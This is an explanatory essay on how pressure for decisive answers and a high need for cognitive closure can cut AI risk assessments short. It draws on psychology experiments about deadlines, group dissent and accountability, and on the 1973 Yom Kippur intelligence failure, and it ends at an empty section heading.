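# Pressure for decisive answers and premature closure in AI risk assessment

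## What closure is, and when it comes too early

Premature closure means ending an inquiry when further work would still be worth the delay. Doctors know it as a source of wrong diagnoses, and researchers who study intelligence failures have used the same idea to explain how analysts missed attacks they had evidence of. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments now assess the dangers of new AI systems on a schedule, and assessors often have to turn weak evidence into a firm answer by a fixed date. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how wanting a firm answer affects judgement, but nobody appears to have measured that desire among people who assess AI risk. Applying the research to them is therefore an inference from other fields and from what companies have published about their own decisions.

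Suppose an assessor at an AI company has spent three weeks testing whether a new model could break into well-defended computer systems. The model solved some of the hardest tasks but failed others that looked easier, and some of the answers may have been in its training data. Release is nine days away. The assessor thinks the model probably hasn't crossed the company's danger threshold, but that another two weeks of testing could change this judgment. The form for reporting the result allows only a yes or a no.

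### The vocabulary of AI assessment

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its staff run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company evaluated a model called Astra with automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The staff could not conclude much from this score because they worried that the model had seen the test material before, so they built a new set from 20 flaws made public more recently.

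A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or further analysis. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

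A rule-out finding is a developer's formal conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made one for o3 and o4-mini. It reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached "High", the level below Critical, in any of the three categories the company tracks.

Developers publish their results mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the tests its developer ran. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September 2026, summarised the main safety results and referred readers to the full system card. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose at a given date. An outside evaluator is an organisation or government agency, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence.

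Several groups want a firm answer from the assessor, for different reasons. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, internal safety advisers can approve a deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, but they advise the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Executives there need something they can act on. Boards want to know that somebody has signed off. Regulators must determine whether a legal duty applies, and legislators want to know whether the law needs changing. Investors care about the release date, and reporters need a conclusion short enough for a headline.

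### Need for closure, seizing and freezing

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski named this wish for a firm answer. *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (Kruglanski, 2004) defines the need for nonspecific closure as the desire for any firm answer to a question rather than confusion or ambiguity. The earlier *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes it as both a stable trait that varies between people and a state that situations can bring on.

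Kruglanski sorts people's motives about knowledge by whether they seek or avoid an answer, and by whether this applies to any answer or only a particular one. An air traveller who wants to know her departure gate is seeking nonspecific closure, because she wants an answer but doesn't mind which gate it is. A mother who hopes to learn that her child did well in a college entrance exam is seeking specific closure. A person whose friends have quarrelled may avoid nonspecific closure by putting off deciding who was right, because any verdict could end a friendship. A student who cannot bear to believe that he failed an exam is avoiding specific closure. This last motive often amounts to wanting the opposite answer, though Kruglanski points out that someone can wish not to lose without caring much about winning.

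All four motives could exist at an AI company. A tired assessor would be content with either answer on the form. A product manager hopes for "no". Someone in the legal department might prefer that nobody wrote down an answer, and an executive who has already announced the release date may not want to hear "yes". It should be possible to distinguish wanting any answer from wanting a particular one by the effect on an inquiry. Pressure for any answer shortens the inquiry whichever way the early results point. Pressure for a particular answer shortens it when the early results are welcome and prolongs it when they are not. If a company accepted every reassuring result at once and sent every alarming one back for more tests, that would fit pressure for a particular answer, and a deadline alone would not explain it.

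In real cases the motives are often mixed. Kruglanski reads the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed everyone aboard, as one such case. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, had a launch deadline, which would raise their need for any answer. A flight schedule, public interest and a promise to Congress of cheap and frequent flights also gave them strong reasons to want the answer to be "go". Engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, felt less deadline pressure and had more to fear from an error in their own product, and they objected most strongly. Their vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, first opposed the launch, then changed his position after being told, as he testified, to take off his engineering hat and put on a management one. Kruglanski's account is persuasive, but he reconstructed it from public records, and nobody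 measured the managers' motives at the time.

Kruglanski expects deadlines to raise the need for closure, along with tedious or tiring work, having to give a judgement at all, and knowing that people whose approval matters admire a definite opinion. Fear of a serious mistake lowers it, as does having to answer for one's judgement afterwards. An AI assessor plausibly works under both sets of conditions, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether its need for closure will be raised or lowered overall. Asking the assessor may not help much either. Kruglanski holds that these motives work outside awareness, so a person under pressure to close and a person under pressure to stay open can both feel that they have looked at about the right amount of evidence.

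A high need for closure creates urgency, which leads people to seize on an early answer, and permanence, which leads them to freeze on it despite later evidence. Which tendency shows depends on whether they have already settled on a view. Before settling, they are eager for information and easy to persuade, but afterwards they are hard to move. Kruglanski and his colleagues also found this pattern in experiments. If AI assessors behave the same way, the order of the evidence matters a good deal. A reassuring benchmark score in the first week would count for more than an expert's worrying discovery in the third, even if the discovery were the better evidence.

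Kruglanski regards the need for closure as neutral in value. Inquiry has no natural end, time is short, and people who never stopped inquiring could never act. He also warns against the opposite failure, "paralysis by analysis". A trained athlete performs better without pondering the next move, and an experienced plumber or cardiologist is usually right to keep to a first diagnosis when a layman suggests another. Freezing on an early answer does harm when the answer is a bad one, and Kruglanski concedes that this is often hard to know in advance. Plumbers have a record of how their past diagnoses turned out, because customers complain when pipes still leak. People who assess AI models have much less of a record, because each new model differs from the last and the disasters that concern them are rare or have never happened.

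### Deciding while the question stays open

An institution can act without first settling what is true. In a 1955 dinner talk, summarised by Lakens (2022) in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, the statistician John Tukey distinguished decisions from conclusions. To decide is to "act for the present as if" something were so. People can do this on very little evidence, and can even act as if two incompatible things were true, as when someone buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that people accept until unusually strong evidence turns up against it, and Tukey held that they should reach it without regard to the consequences. The philosopher Michael Bratman makes a related distinction in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), where he argues that practical pressures can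 make it reasonable to accept a proposition for the purposes of one situation without believing it.

The line between conclusions and decisions is not perfectly clear. Justin Esarey objected, in the Society for Political Methodology's *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, that people must also decide how to draw conclusions. Lakens grants that researchers often have to decide that an earlier finding is worth building on when they would rather conclude that it is. Still, AI companies have made serious use of the distinction.

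In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, aimed mainly at stopping people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy requires the stricter standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. OpenAI likewise treated *ChatGPT agent* as High capability in biology and chemistry at launch, without "definitive evidence" that the product had reached that level.

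In Astra's case, the two steps happened at different times. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on evaluations from the previous few days and the views of experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists its immediate measures, including tighter security and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The factual question stayed open for another 25 days. On 1 September, after more tests, the company announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Further inquiry led OpenAI towards the more burdensome answer, which is the opposite of what would happen if it had frozen on a convenient one.

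Acting as if the worse answer were true takes much of the pressure off the assessor, who no longer has to rule that answer out by a deadline. But some of that pressure moves to another question, which then needs a firm answer. Anthropic could leave the ASL-3 question open in 2025 only because it had ruled out the need for still more advanced protections. OpenAI could release a Critical model only if it believed that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

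News coverage can also blur this distinction. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level in cybersecurity. Axios quoted this under a headline that most readers would take for a finding, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By contrast, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that the assessment of Astra was preliminary and that OpenAI had yet to make a final determination.

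### When stopping is premature

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) define premature closure as a doctor accepting a diagnosis early and then giving less consideration to the alternatives. They attribute it to confidence in a misleading first hypothesis, and they measured it by how long medical students spent reading a case. Reading time is a sensible measure when the experimenter knows the right diagnosis. It is less useful in AI risk assessment, where nobody knows the right answer and a short inquiry may have been long enough. There, whether an inquiry ended too early has to be judged by the resources more work would require and what it might reveal.

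Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model has a serious flaw. Two more weeks of testing would find the flaw, if it exists, half the time. Finding it averts a loss of 1,000 units, and the delay costs 10. The testing is worth

0.04 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 20 units,

which is twice its cost, so stopping now is premature. If the delay cost 30 units, stopping now would be right, although the model and the tests would be exactly the same.

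The testers can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. If they find nothing in the first two weeks, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. If another two weeks of tests would again catch a flaw half the time, those tests are worth about 10.2 units, slightly more than their cost of 10. If they also find nothing, the chance falls to about 1% and a third round is worth only about 5 units, so the testers should stop, even though a flaw may still be there.

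In practice the assessor knows hardly any of these numbers. Estimating the 4% is roughly the purpose of the assessment. The assessor can't know that the tests catch half of all flaws without knowing about the flaws they missed. The loss of 1,000 stands for harms that mostly have not happened yet. The cost of delay is the best known of the four, because a finance department can estimate lost sales, but this estimate leaves out what the public loses by waiting for a useful product. The answer also depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance of a flaw is 2% instead of 4%, the first fortnight of testing only breaks even, and telling 2% from 4% would take much better evidence than a handful of mixed benchmark scores. The 4% also doesn't show whether the assessor is sure of it or more or less made it up.

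The calculation also assumes that somebody would act on the discovery. If the executives would release the model anyway, the testing is worth nothing. Its value also depends on who bears the loss. A company that expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage would value the two weeks of testing at 5 units and skip them to save 10, even though they are worth 20 to everyone taken together. That is premature closure from the public's point of view, even if nobody's judgement was distorted. So an inquiry that ended too early is not by itself evidence that the people running it had a high need for closure.

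A release without incident also does not show that the company was right to skip the testing, since in the example a company that skips it has no incident 96 times in 100.

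## What deadlines do to judgement in experiments

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested how deadlines affect judgement by giving two groups the same evidence, hurrying only one, and comparing their answers. Nobody can do this with a real release decision, which can't be repeated under different conditions. The experiments have mostly used students and short tasks. Psychologists have also used noise, boredom, tiredness and vodka, on the theory that people are keener to finish thinking when it takes more effort.

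### First impressions and first numbers

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They varied how much time pressure participants felt and how much they feared that someone would evaluate their judgement and find it wrong. They predicted that time pressure would make people more likely to stick with an early answer, and that fear of evaluation would make them less likely to do so.

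The first experiment concerned impressions of a person. People who hear good things about someone and then bad things often end up with a better opinion than people who hear the same things in the reverse order. Psychologists call this the primacy effect. It is an error, because a fact doesn't become more important by arriving first. In Kruglanski's account, the effect grew under time pressure and shrank when participants expected to answer for their judgements. Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the result in three more experiments. In two of them, the researchers varied participants' fear of error by changing how much a mistake would harm the person they were judging.

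Another of the 1983 experiments, involving Israelis of Ashkenazi and Sephardi origin, applied the same predictions to ethnic stereotypes. The third dealt with numerical estimates, which is closer to what risk assessors do. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to start from a number already in their heads, called an anchor, and move too little away from it. Kruglanski and Freund had participants judge the likelihood of compound events. People who start from the chance of one thing happening usually guess too high when the event requires several things to happen, and too low when any one of them is enough.

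Suppose, for example, that a cyberattack has five stages and that a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of completing all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Someone who starts from 80% and adjusts too little will overestimate it. Now suppose that a safeguard can fail in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one failure is

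1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

which someone who starts from 10% will underestimate. In the experiment, time pressure generally made both kinds of error larger, and expecting to give an account made both smaller. A hurried assessor who reasoned like these students would worry too much about the attack and too little about the safeguard.

So hurry seems to push people towards whatever explanation comes to mind first, which need not be a reassuring one. Donna Webster showed this in 1993 by changing how attractive a task seemed. Participants heard a speaker criticise student exchange programmes and judged what she really thought. Some of them knew that she'd had little choice about what to say, a kind of constraint to which people usually give too little weight. Webster made the task seem tedious to some participants by promising them a comedy video afterwards, and appealing to others by promising a lecture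 on multivariate statistics. The bored participants gave the constraint even less weight than the others did. In a later study, she first drew attention to the way people in experiments say what they think the experimenter wants, then had participants read an essay on the same subject. This time the bored participants put more weight on the writer's circumstances than the others did, provided that the writer's known opinion also fitted the essay.

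In 1999, Chiu, Hong, Menon and Morris gave Chinese and American participants a story in which either a herd of cattle or a single bull broke out of an enclosure and hit a farmer. Without much time pressure, the two nationalities gave similar explanations. Under high time pressure, the Chinese participants put more weight on the animals' character in the herd story, and the Americans did so in the single-bull story. At an AI company, the first explanation to come to mind might be comforting, because the last few models turned out fine, or alarming, because many of the staff joined out of worry about AI. The experiments give little reason to expect that deadlines always favour release.

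People who want to finish a task also seek less information. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) had psychology students play a personnel manager assessing a job applicant. The students could ask for a résumé, references, transcripts and other documents, and they knew how many pages each had. Those who had just sat a final examination asked for fewer pages than those who did the task before or after an ordinary class. Students who knew they would have to answer for their judgement asked for more.

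People can consider fewer possibilities without feeling less sure of their answer. In *What makes you so sure*, Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987) showed participants enlarged photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, taken from odd angles. They told some participants that having clear-cut opinions is a sign of intelligence, and others that identifying the objects correctly is. The first group thought of fewer possibilities for each object. Across the experiments, a stronger desire for a clear answer was also associated with higher confidence. Kruglanski's explanation is that people who have thought of fewer alternatives have fewer reasons to doubt the one they chose.

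*The Interplay of Information Diagnosticity and Need for Cognitive Closure* reports two consumer experiments that narrow this finding. A high need for closure raised people's confidence in a choice when the information did little to tell the options apart, but not when the information was good. Evidence about dangerous capabilities often doesn't clearly favor one conclusion. If the result carries over to AI risk assessment, an assessor's confidence is least informative when executives would most like to rely on it.

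### Starting with an opinion, or without one

Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) tested whether pressure affects people who already have an opinion differently from people who don't. Participants acted as jurors in a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company. Half of them read a legal analysis that gave them grounds for a fairly definite opinion, and the rest got only the facts. Each participant then discussed the verdict with another juror, who was secretly working for the experimenters and always took the opposite side. To create pressure, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer in the room during some sessions.

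The noise made jurors who had not seen the legal analysis easier to persuade and quicker to give up arguing, but it made jurors who had seen the analysis harder to persuade. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the printer noise and used a questionnaire to find people who generally want firm answers. These people behaved much like the jurors in the noisy room.

Searching for information follows the same pattern. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) describes an experiment by Kruglanski, Peri and Zakai (1991) in which participants had to work out who had made a drawing. It reports that people with a high need for closure searched more intensively when they had no good basis for an initial judgement. The paper also reviews research on shoppers, in which those who wanted closure looked for less information about a product they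 knew and had an opinion on, but for more when choosing between two unfamiliar brands.

Strojny and colleagues complain that psychologists now treat the need for closure as another name for shallow thinking, which the theory never claimed. They also say that many experiments cannot separate searching for an answer from defending one. In one experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski, participants trying to identify a barely visible digit could flash it onto a screen as often as they liked, and those with a raised need for closure did so least. They may have settled on an answer sooner than everyone else, or at the same speed and then refused to check it. Strojny and colleagues add that ability matters. Yoram Bar-Tal's early work, for instance, linked a desire for structure to simplified thinking only in people who were good at imposing structure.

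This matters for AI assessment because a team rarely starts without an opinion. If last year's model received a rule-out finding and the new one looks like a modest improvement, the assessors begin with an opinion, and a deadline might make them defend it. If the model can do something no earlier model could, the same deadline might make them search hard and then accept the view of the first colleague who sounds sure. The second team would at least have searched, but neither approach would be a good way to reach a finding.

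In 1992, Ditto and Lopez tested how wanting a particular answer affects people's judgement. They gave participants a fake medical test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who believed they had the deficiency took longer to decide the test was complete than those who believed they didn't. In another version, the researchers told everyone that they had the enzyme, but told only some that it was bad for them. That group listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled the result. In a later study, Ditto and others told people that blood sugar could sometimes cause a false reading. People given bad news judged the test less accurate when a false reading was likely than when it was unlikely, while people given good news ignored the likelihood.

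The reasons people gave for doubting a bad result may each have been reasonable. Taken together, they showed bias, because people with good results did not look for such reasons.

### How a dissenter becomes an obstacle

AI risk findings usually come from groups, and unlike a lone juror, a group under pressure has to agree. In the sessions with the noisy printer, participants expressed a stronger desire to reach agreement with the other juror, whether or not they had firm opinions of their own.

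Kruglanski and Webster tested in 1991 how deadline pressure affects a group's treatment of someone who disagrees. Groups of Israeli scouts had to choose between two sites for their annual two-week working camp: an established kibbutz with a swimming pool, lawns and tennis courts, or a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealists and overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, the researchers recruited one scout of average popularity to argue for either the desert or the kibbutz.

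The recruit spoke near the start, near the deadline, or at that same late point after the researchers had postponed the deadline. Scouts who argued for the desert were rated much the same whenever they spoke. Those who argued for the swimming pool lost no standing if they spoke early, a good deal if they spoke late with the deadline postponed, and the most if they spoke just before the deadline. Because the groups with a postponed deadline still had plenty of time, their displeasure suggests that a long discussion also makes a group less tolerant of disagreement, perhaps because it has mostly made up its mind, and that extending a deadline at the last moment will undo only part of the damage.

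In a second experiment, students at the University of Maryland who favoured drug tests for athletes discussed a case in which an accomplice of the researchers argued against them. They rated this dissenter lower when the room was noisy. To check whether the noise had simply put the students in a bad mood, the researchers let some groups decide by majority vote. Those groups heard the same noise but did not rate the dissenter lower.

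When a group must reach a unanimous answer by a deadline and most members already lean the same way, one person's objection can keep the group from finishing. The psychologists Leon Festinger and Stanley Schachter identified three ways out: the majority can persuade the objector, change its own mind, or stop counting the objector as one of the group. Persuasion and reconsideration take time the group lacks, while rejection is quick. The group might have welcomed the same argument an hour earlier, but now the argument keeps the meeting from ending. If a majority can decide without the objector, it has much less reason to mind the objection.

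In a 1999 study of negotiation, De Grada and colleagues put students at the University of Rome into 24 groups of four. Each student played a department manager and argued for a share of a cash prize for one of their own workers. After half an hour, the researchers imposed time pressure on half of the groups. The hurried groups took another 20 minutes on average to finish, and the rest took another 36. In the hurried groups, a larger share of remarks dealt with the task and a smaller share were friendly or supportive. That may have been an improvement, but friendly remarks can also make it easier to disagree with someone and go on working with them.

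Their second study is more troubling, though it is small. It compared five groups of people who had scored high on the need for closure with five groups who had scored low. Afterwards the participants answered questions about whether, for instance, they had kept dissenting views to themselves so that the group could finish in time. The high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, and two observers who watched the recordings without knowing which groups were which also reported more of it in those groups. Control of the conversation was also more unequal in the high-scoring groups, with some members holding the floor against interruption much more than others. Pierro and colleagues found the same inequality in 2003 with another 12 groups, along with a closer link between holding the floor and an autocratic manner.

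New members may help less than one would hope. In a 2001 experiment by Stefano Livi, groups of three answered marketing questions about new software. In the first round, two members were accomplices who gave low figures. Livi then replaced one member after each round, so the accomplices were soon gone, and continued for eight rounds. The low figures lasted longer in groups that worked with a noisy air conditioner. On this evidence, an AI company that replaces its evaluators but keeps its deadlines could pass an old assumption on to people who never saw the reasons for it.

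### Answerable to whom, and for what

In several of these experiments, people under deadlines were less likely to settle early when they had to answer for their judgements. The most striking case is another study by Webster, from 1993, in which groups of three students chose among candidates for a campus political office. The researcher gave each member facts that made candidate A look best, but the group's combined facts favoured candidate C. A group could discover this only if its members shared facts that the others hadn't read.

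Before the discussion, the students drank orange juice, some of it mixed with a low or moderate dose of vodka. The more alcohol they'd had, the less they mentioned facts that only they knew, and the less often their group chose C. But alcohol made no significant difference in the groups that expected to explain their decision to the experimenter on tape. AI assessments also depend on people sharing what only they know, since the person who understands virology is seldom the person who knows how the model was trained.

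Accountability doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a deadline. Kruglanski and Freund had expected time pressure to matter more among people who feared evaluation than among people who didn't, presumably because those with nothing to fear would settle early anyway. This may be compatible with accountability helping in other conditions, since a slightly drunk student can compensate by trying harder, but effort doesn't give anyone more time. If so, accountability would help tired or bored assessors more than it would help conscientious ones who have too little time.

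Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead to more careful and self-critical thought. Such thought is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and has not revealed its own view. It also helps if the audience asks how people reached their judgement rather than whether things turned out well. Webster's students were close to this ideal, because they knew beforehand that they would have to explain their reasoning and the experimenter had no obvious favourite.

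People who know what their audience thinks can satisfy it most easily by agreeing, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. An AI assessor who reports to executives with a public launch date can easily guess what they want to hear. If the assessor has to write a justification only after signing the form, it will probably defend the decision already made. Holding evaluators accountable could therefore make their judgement better or worse, depending on how it is arranged.

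People can be held accountable for their process, which means showing which tests they ran, what else they considered and why they stopped, or for the outcome, which means getting credit or blame for what happens later. Researchers have often favoured process accountability, partly because people who expect blame for a bad outcome may stick to a failing choice to avoid admitting the mistake. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues complicated this advice in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). They assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time, but the second group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

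Forecasters in the tournament could learn from their errors because their questions were resolved within months. A finding that a model cannot contribute to a catastrophe may never be confirmed or refuted. AI companies could still borrow from the tournament for smaller judgements, many of which can be checked. For example, an assessor might predict whether another month of work will raise a model's score on a hacking test above 50%, and find out a month later. For the main finding, they would have to rely mostly on questions about method.

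### Disputes about what the experiments measure

Some of these experiments changed people's circumstances, and others sorted people by questionnaire, a method that has had more critics. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, treat the need for closure as a single motive that shows itself in several ways. Their 42-item scale measures desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness, and researchers commonly add the answers up into one score.

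Steven Neuberg and his colleagues objected in 1997 that the scale measures more than one thing. The decisiveness items do not fit well with the others, and much of the rest resembles an older scale for the need for structure. Someone who hates uncertainty and agonises over every decision could get the same total as someone who is untroubled by uncertainty and decides easily, although the theory makes opposite predictions about them. Kruglanski and his colleagues rejected the criticism. In his 2004 book, Kruglanski maintains that the scale has held up well across languages and settings, but he acknowledges continued work to improve it.

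In *The need for closure concept disclosed*, Roets (2007) argued, seemingly correctly, that the original decisiveness items largely measure whether people *can* decide quickly, while the theory is about whether they *want* to. For example, someone who reports making important decisions quickly and confidently is describing an ability. Later versions of the scale replaced those items. Results based on the original total score, including the comparison of five groups with five in Rome, therefore deserve less trust than results based on an actual deadline.

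Deadlines and noise have their own problem, though, because they may make people want to stop but also leave them less able to go on. Roets calls this the dual effect of such manipulations. A juror beside a clattering printer might ignore a good argument because she wants to be finished or because she can't follow it, and a drunk student may forget what he read. Webster tried to deal with this by measuring her students' need for closure and showing that it accounted statistically for the effect of the vodka. But she measured it by their confidence in the group's choice, their desire to agree and their desire to do so quickly, and alcohol could raise all three without one shared motive behind them.

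The better evidence for motivation comes from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing their ability to judge, either by promising them a comedy video after a speech or by letting a group decide by majority vote. The desire to finish therefore probably has a real effect, and experiments with noise, alcohol and very short deadlines probably exaggerate it by also reducing ability. The difference would matter to an AI company because hiring more evaluators would help if the staff were overloaded, but would help much less if everyone wanted the question closed.

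### Replication, and the distance from students to experts

The early samples were small. The three experiments of 1983 averaged about 115 participants, and each varied both time pressure and fear of evaluation, which leaves fewer than 30 people for each combination. Samples of that size produce unstable estimates. Kruglanski's book also generally gives the direction of an effect without its size, so it shows that hurried people relied more on early information, but not how much more.

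Kruglanski lists many later experiments that point the same way. For the primacy effect, he cites studies from 1985, 1991, 1994 and 1996, and he was an author of all of them. Most also changed the method, for example by using tiredness instead of a deadline. Changing the method can show that a result is general, but it also lets researchers excuse a failed study by concluding that this particular form of pressure did not work. Vermeir's study of shoppers choosing detergents and margarines, and Chiu's work on the cattle story, are more reassuring because other research groups ran them.

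Many psychology findings from this period have failed to replicate, which is another reason for caution. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 published experiments, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, against 97% of the originals. Anchoring has replicated much better. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reproduced it strongly across dozens of samples, but did not test whether time pressure makes it stronger, which is the relevant question for deadlines.

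Even if every result were solid, I would not trust an estimate of how pressure affects specialists that came from student data alone. A student who spends half an hour on an imaginary lawsuit has no reputation to protect and will never hear of the case again, unlike a specialist who spends three weeks on a model. The specialist's first guess is also more likely to be right. These differences could make pressure less harmful to specialists' judgement, but others could make it more harmful. Specialists usually arrive with opinions, and the jury experiment suggests that pressure makes people with opinions harder to persuade. They also have to keep working with the colleagues they contradict, which the students in Rome did not.

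An AI company could run its own experiment. It could take the test results for an old model whose abilities are now well known and give them to evaluators who hadn't worked on it. Half would see the worrying results first and half would see them last. Some in each half would have two days to reach a finding and others two weeks. If the order of the results changed the findings much more among those with two days, the company would have evidence that short deadlines affect its own staff's judgement.

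## Israel in 1973: the value placed on a clear answer

Arie Kruglanski and the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph also used Kruglanski's theory to study why Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely just before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. The attack came on 6 October, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, and the 19 days of fighting killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers.

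Time pressure explains little of this failure. The analysts had held the same view of Egypt for years and kept it even as the signs against it built up. Their chief pressed them more for a clear answer than for a quick one.

### What Egypt would need before it fought

Israel depended heavily on early warning because it could not afford a huge standing army and relied on reservists who left their jobs when called up. Oren (2022) explains in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that frequent false alarms would have been unbearable, but complacency would have been disastrous. Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had firmly promised the army that he would provide warning, according to *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*, the news agency JTA's account of the official inquiry.

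Zeira's analysts relied on an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force. Egypt needed advanced strike aircraft or missiles from the Soviet bloc to do this, and it did not yet have them. The analysts also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The conception drew on reliable sources and seemed to have proved correct several times.

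During 1972, however, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, changed his plan and decided to seize a limited part of Sinai, the peninsula Israel had captured in 1967, under the protection of improved air defences. He hoped this would start a political process to recover the rest. He no longer needed the aircraft, but Israeli analysts went on treating their absence as a reason to expect peace.

Israel received warnings from many sources before the war. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir and told her that Syrian forces were in position to attack, though Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute exactly what he said. Israeli observers saw Egyptian and Syrian forces deploying along the borders. Egypt let its soldiers break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out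 of Syria. About a week before the war, Israel had also received a report that Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal. According to Israel National News, intelligence officers did not pass it to the army's chief of staff because it seemed illogical.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found that military intelligence began to lose confidence in its view only on the morning of Friday 5 October. Its summary still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". That night the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian spy, in London. Marwan told him that war would start the next day. The warning gave Israel's leaders about ten hours, too little time to call up the reserves properly.

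### Two men and their idea of an estimate

Roberta Wohlstetter's influential 1962 book on Pearl Harbor blamed that surprise on a lack of concrete warnings and the difficulty of telling signals from noise. Later studies of the 1973 war, by contrast, found that reliable warnings had arrived and people had misread them, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) attributes the misreading to a high need for closure among leading intelligence officers, above all Zeira and Lieutenant-Colonel Yona Bandman, the senior analyst for Egypt.

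Their first evidence is how the two men behaved at work. According to Kruglanski, both were authoritarian and decisive, and dismissed long, open discussions as "bullshit". Bandman would not let anyone change even a comma in a document he had written. Research links a high need for closure to an authoritarian manner and a dislike of people who disagree.

A few months before the war, Zeira told members of the Israeli parliament that the chief of staff had to make clear decisions. The best support Zeira could give him, if this was objectively possible, was therefore "an estimate as clear and as sharp as possible". The usual view is that an intelligence officer should tell policymakers when the evidence is ambiguous. Zeira admitted that a clear estimate might prove to be "a clear and sharp mistake", and he regarded that as the risk of his job. His position has the merit of making somebody responsible,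 but the soldiers on the Suez Canal bore most of the risk.

Clear estimates are easier to produce when nobody is arguing. At least one person heard Zeira say that officers who had thought war likely in the spring of 1973 should not expect promotion. Neither Zeira nor Bandman would give policymakers any estimate but his own. Intelligence officers in the navy and the army's Northern Command thought an attack was coming, but their views never reached the government. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. The Israeli scouts in Kruglanski's experiment turned against a dissenter mainly when a deadline was near, but Zeira made his threat about promotion months before anything like a deadline.

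The acts that best fit the theory are from the last day. About 20 hours before the attack, Zeira delayed circulating information that the Soviets knew of Egypt's and Syria's plans. The Agranat Commission found that, early on 6 October, he accepted that war would break out that day. But Kruglanski describes him as still casting doubt on it by arguing that Sadat had no political need for war and that the Egyptian army would not cross the canal. Bandman refused to sign a document that called war likely and wrote another that called it unlikely.

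These are all examples of freezing, and examples of seizing are much harder to find. Zeira insisted long afterwards that he had inherited the conception, as Defense News' *40 Years Later, Conflicted Accounts of Yom Kippur War* reports. Nobody seems to have recorded whether he accepted it at once or after long thought. If he did inherit it, the conception took shape under his predecessor, Aharon Yariv, whom many people remember as more open to disagreement. Zeira's closed-mindedness may have prolonged the mistake, but it probably did not cause it.

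### Deception, monopoly and experience

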